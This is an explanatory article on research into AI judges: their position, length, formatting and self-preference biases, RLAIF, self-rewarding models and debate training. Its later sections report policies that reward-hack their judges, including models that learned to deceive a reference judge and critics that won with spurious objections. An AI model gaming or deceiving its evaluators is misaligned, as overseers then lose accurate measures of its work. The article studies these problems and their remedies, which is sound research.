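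Combining swapping, reasoning and scoring in this way raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, the best result in the study. It made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. These figures include ties, so they are roughly comparable to GPT-4's 66% in 2023. The small gain since then may have more to do with noise in the human votes than with the judges.

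Swapping the order of the answers can also make judges less accurate. Soumik tested the judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Asking twice, with the order swapped the second time, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. Step-by-step reasoning without swapping raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

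### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by padding 23 answers that contained numbered lists, repeating each list in different words. One padded answer, about how genetic information flows in a cell, explained transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%, or two of the 23. They proposed no specific remedy, though the standard prompt already included an instruction to ignore length.

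Soumik ran a similar test with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The study also compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. In the table, a score of +1 means that the judge always preferred the longer or formatted version, and −1 means that it always preferred the shorter or plain one.

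| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for markdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Verbosity bias persists in some newer judges, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly prefers the shorter answer. All five judges could identify when a longer answer was better. On 25 other pairs, each made up of a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, they chose the complete answer 88–100% of the time.

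Most of the AI judges chose markdown much more often than people did, though preferring it could be reasonable if it makes answers easier to read. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs, a tiny sample, chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

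### Self-preference

A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and for Claude-v1 the gap was 25%. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the data were limited. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether the bias existed.

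To separate bias from quality, a study has to compare answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models respond to 100 prompts and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score every response. They treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their responses scored 9.25 and 9.375.

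Each model then compared its own responses with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own response both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given response both times when other models had written both:

$$\beta = P(\text{chooses own twice}) - P(\text{chooses a given other twice})$$

The baseline is necessary because an inconsistent judge will rarely choose any response twice. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own response twice in 74.1% of cases, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its $\beta$ was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a $\beta$ of −0.229, so it tended to reject its own responses. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three did neither.

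Better models were not reliably less biased. DeepSeek-V3 had a bias ($\beta$) of 0.024, but the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of 0.226. Both picked the better response 82% of the time when the gap in quality was large.

The control depends on the accuracy of the scores it uses. Three human experts grouped responses by quality in a sample chosen to be difficult, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs. The method also can't fully separate a model's preference for its own responses from a preference for their style, or for models from the same company. For example, a judge that scores long answers higher and also writes long answers will seem to favor its own.

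To reduce judges' bias toward their own responses, Yang and colleagues had them choose the better response on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models where it was strong. Asking judges to reason step by step sometimes made it slightly worse.

### Bias inside the judge

Judges also respond to claims about an answer that have nothing to do with its content. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 with and without such cues. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the scores Llama 3.1 8B gave by 1.56 points on average. Favourable cues had much less effect, and a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered its scores slightly. The exception was a statement that the author had carefully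 revised the answer, which raised them. GPT-4.1 was the least affected judge, but negative cues still lowered its scores by 0.36 points on average.

The researchers then looked at three smaller open models to see how this happens. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. For each type of cue, they compared the activations for answers with and without it, and found a direction $v$ in which the cue tended to shift them. They then changed the activations $h$ at one layer themselves:

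$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ made the judge give an unaltered answer about the score it would have given with the cue added, and a negative $\alpha$ made it score an answer with the cue almost as if the cue weren't there. Shifts of the same size in random directions had less than a tenth of the effect, so the direction does influence the score, though the cue may also affect the score in other ways.

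A simple classifier based on these directions could also predict when a cue would lower the score on three benchmarks it had not seen in training. It reached 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. The classifier could help developers find unreliable labels, but only if they have access to the judge's activations. Xu and colleagues did not test position bias or self-preference in this way.

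### Preferred answers and correct answers

When judging answers, GPT-4 can misgrade a math problem that it can solve. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45, for a total of \$280. The two assistants being judged answered \$115 and \$295. GPT-4 calculated the correct subtotals of \$100, \$90 and \$90, but added them up to \$295 and judged that answer correct. When given only the question, it answered \$280. Giving GPT-4 a reference answer made such mistakes much rarer.

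People make mistakes like this too, especially when questions are hard or time is short. A judge that agrees with them may have learned to prefer the answer that looks more convincing. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore tested judges on answers whose correctness a program could check. They argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass both checks.

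JudgeBench tests AI judges on 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the pairs came from questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Since the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

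GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing as a judge. But the test is harder for it than for other models, because the pairs come from questions that it couldn't answer reliably. Current models would probably do far better, since they can solve much harder problems than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. However, a model can still misjudge answers to a problem it can solve, as GPT-4 did with the problem about books.

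### Why consistent errors matter more in training

Two judges can have the same agreement rate and be very different to train on. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that a judge copies their choices but flips the label at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The judge then labels A as better with probability

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

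If $p$ is 0.9 and the judge flips 20% of labels, $p'$ is 0.74. A is still the more likely winner, and this holds for every pair as long as the judge flips fewer than half the labels. With enough data, the errors average out and the reward model learns the right order. But the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.05, which may slow training.

Now suppose that the judge never flips labels at random but always gives markdown a bonus $b$:

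$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,m(y),$$

where $r$ is the reward that reflects people's preferences, and $m(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ uses markdown and 0 otherwise. More labels don't help here, because they just teach the reward model the bonus more accurately. The policy can then collect the bonus on every answer by adding headings and bullet points, which is much easier than improving the content. On a fixed set of answers this judge might agree with people as often as the random one, especially if few pairs differ in formatting. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could amplify a judge's biases in this way.

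Position bias can affect many verdicts, but it is less dangerous in training than a bias toward length, formatting or style. The policy doesn't control the order in which the judge sees the answers, so if that order is random, position bias acts much like random noise. But the policy can learn to write answers with whatever length, formatting and style the judge prefers. Asking the same judge repeatedly won't remove these preferences, because it will make the same error each time.

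## Models trained on a judge's scores, including their own

In direct RLAIF, the judge's score is the reward, so training immediately reinforces anything the judge overrates. Lee and colleagues still found that direct RLAIF worked better than canonical RLAIF with a judge of the same size.

### Google's results with direct RLAIF

For summaries, the researchers told the judge that it was an expert rater and asked for a score from 1 ("awful") to 10 ("perfect"). If the judge gives a summary a probability of 0.5 for a 7, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.2 for a 9, the expected score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.7, or about 0.49 on the scale from −1 to 1 if the rescaling is linear. A second summary with a probability of 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 6 has an expected score of 6.9, or about 0.31 after rescaling. The most likely score is 7 for both summaries, but the policy still learns to prefer the first.

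This judge can't go stale the way a reward model can, because it wasn't trained on the policy's early answers. But it stays fixed during training, so its biases persist throughout.

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, and human raters compared the finished policies.

| Comparison on summaries | As rated | Length-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct RLAIF win rate over SFT | 74% | 65% |
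| Same-size canonical RLAIF win rate over SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF win rate over same-size canonical RLAIF | 60% | 56% |

Because people did the grading, the policy can't have won just by exploiting the judge. The researchers suggest that direct RLAIF did better because nothing is lost in training a reward model to copy the judge, and there is no reward model to go stale. Avoiding position bias may also have helped. PaLM 2 Extra-Small had a strong position bias when it compared summaries for the canonical version, but this couldn't arise in direct RLAIF, where it saw one summary at a time.

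In helpful dialogue, raters preferred direct RLAIF to SFT 66% of the time. The judge and the starting policy were the same model with the same weights, so the model improved by training on its own scores, with no stronger model to learn from. Lee and colleagues give length-corrected figures for direct RLAIF only on summaries, so longer replies may explain some of the gain in dialogue.

### Meta's self-rewarding models

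Google's judge stayed frozen during training, even when it began as a copy of the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) update the judge as well. Their model scores its own answers and trains on the results, and the updated model judges the next round. If training makes it a better judge, each round should get better labels than the last.

The researchers, at Meta and New York University, started the loop by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. To make these, they had a model write critiques and scores for answers that people had ranked, and kept the critiques whose scores matched the human ranking.

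In each round, a separate, fixed Llama 2 chat model supplies new prompts. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt and scores every answer three times on a five-point rubric. An answer earns a point for being relevant, and further points for covering much of the question, answering it usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge without padding. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores become a preference pair, and the other two go unused. If all four averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair. The model then trains on the pairs with DPO.

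Yuan and colleagues count the fine-tuning on human data as the first of three iterations, so the model trained on its own judgments only twice. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

| Measure | Iteration 1 (human data) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
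| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench score, maths, coding and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench score, other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. The win rates aren't corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also compared the models' answers with the SFT model's themselves on 50 instructions, with three of them judging each pair blind. The later models won by more, as they had when GPT-4 was the judge. This procedure guards against favouritism, but not against a shared preference for longer answers.

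The model became a slightly better judge, although most of its skill came from training on human data. A version fine-tuned on the 3,200 instructions alone agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the judging examples raised this by 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added another 3.0. Without the judging examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4, so the first round produced only 541 preference pairs, compared with 3,964 in the main experiment.

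Gains in maths were small, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-rewarding rounds. Yuan and colleagues think their method mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. That seems to me to fit the numbers, since a model that can't solve a problem will struggle to pick the correct solution out of four.

They also tried simple imitation, adding 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5 to the fine-tuning data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT model and lost 30%. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from the contrast between two answers even when copying the better one doesn't help.

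### Why the gains run out

Self-rewarding trains the model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes a version that also trains the judging. Llama 3 8B Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the model then compares its judgments in pairs and picks the one in each pair that applies the rubric better. DPO then trains the model on the best and worst answers and on the best and worst judgments.

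The researchers also stopped the answers from growing. They treated all scores near the top as equal and chose the shortest of those answers as the preferred one, then chose the longest answer from those near the bottom as the rejected one. A parameter $\rho$ sets how wide these bands are. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top band starts at

$$(1-0.4)\times 5 + 0.4\times 3 = 4.2,$$

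and the bottom band ends at 3.8. With this rule, answers stayed at around 2,000 characters through four rounds.

The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about 4 points of the 16.5-point gain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions, the scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

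The model's judging soon became more biased towards high scores. When two judgments gave an answer different scores, the model at first chose the higher score 63.0% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 97.7% of the time. Training on those choices raised the average score it gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds. The model's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

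Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, also saw answers get worse in a self-judging loop, which they ran as a baseline for their own method. Their method needs no judging prompt. The DPO derivation shows that a policy trained with DPO implies a reward for every answer, $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before that training. They used this reward, minus a penalty for length, to pick the best and worst of 16 answers, and mixed in some of the original preference data.

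| Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, judging its own answers | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, implied reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr 7B, judging its own answers | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, implied reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

The implied reward worked better for two rounds, but then its results also fell sharply, so the rubric can't be the only cause of the decline. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that new ones would have helped. Each of the four rounds of Meta-Rewarding used a fresh sample of 5,000 prompts and showed no such drop, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

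### A theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical account of why repeated rounds help and then level off. Their version has no rubric. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y|x)$$

The formula for the best possible policy in the DPO derivation shows what this reward does. With the current model as the starting point, the next one is

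$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 1, so the most likely answer comes to dominate whether or not it is correct. If $\beta$ is 1 and the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first answer's probability rises to 0.66 after one round and 0.87 after two.

Real training only approximates this, because each round uses a limited number of samples, $n$. Fu and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

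$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right),$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the model is at the start. It is the average of one divided by the probability of the favourite answer, so it equals 100 if that probability is always 1%. The lowest probability that any favourite has in any round is $c$, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its runner-up.

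The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a poor start matters less each round. The other term doesn't depend on the number of rounds, which produces the plateau. Fu and colleagues connect this plateau to experiments, where most of the gain comes early.

However, the theorem is about the model's confidence in its own favourite answer. It doesn't show that people would like that answer, and it doesn't predict the third-round fall that Chen and colleagues saw. It also doesn't cover the high scores that Meta's method can give to answers the model was unlikely to write.

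### Similar judges, different policies

The self-rewarding studies graded their models mostly with GPT-4. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested what happens when one AI judge supplies the reward and a stronger one checks the result (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, had it score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

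Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning. Each judge's expected score then served as the reward for training policies for up to 1,200 steps, as in direct RLAIF. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect agreement.

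| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Became very high |

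A judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers barely predicts whether policies trained on its scores will end in reward hacking. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet policies trained on the 14B judge's scores ended in reward hacking. They scored close to the maximum of 9 with that judge, while the reference judge gave them lower scores. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

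The amount of reasoning also mattered. Judges trained on short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, led to worse reward hacking than judges that used about 200. Policies trained with either kind of judge scored lower than those trained with the main 8B reasoning judge, which used nearly 1,000 tokens.

But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies trained with the best reasoning judges got their high scores by learning to deceive the reference judge. The deception also worked on other AI judges. A stronger AI judge is therefore not enough to check a policy trained with a weaker one, especially if the weaker judge learned from the stronger.

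### Debate as a remedy

One response is to help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a second player to point out mistakes in the policy's answers before the judge gave its verdict.

The experiments used competition-style maths problems with known answers, so reward hacking could be measured directly. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout. In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same policy model plays both the solver and a critic that reads the solution and argues against it. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver gets 0.75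 and the critic 0.25. Neither version uses the known answers for training.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. This was a modest gain of two points of accuracy, and the more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This is very useful on tasks without known answers, where a developer can't easily tell when to stop training.

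Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge-only baseline then collapsed faster, and adding a critic slowed the decline. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further, almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

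The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer criticisms. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was on, but it learned slowly.

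Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They attribute the difference to the other team's easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training, and to a tight limit on the model's reasoning. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing one factor at a time. The DeepMind team also hasn't tried debate training on tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research or value judgments, where the judge would find it harder to reject a persuasive but mistaken criticism.
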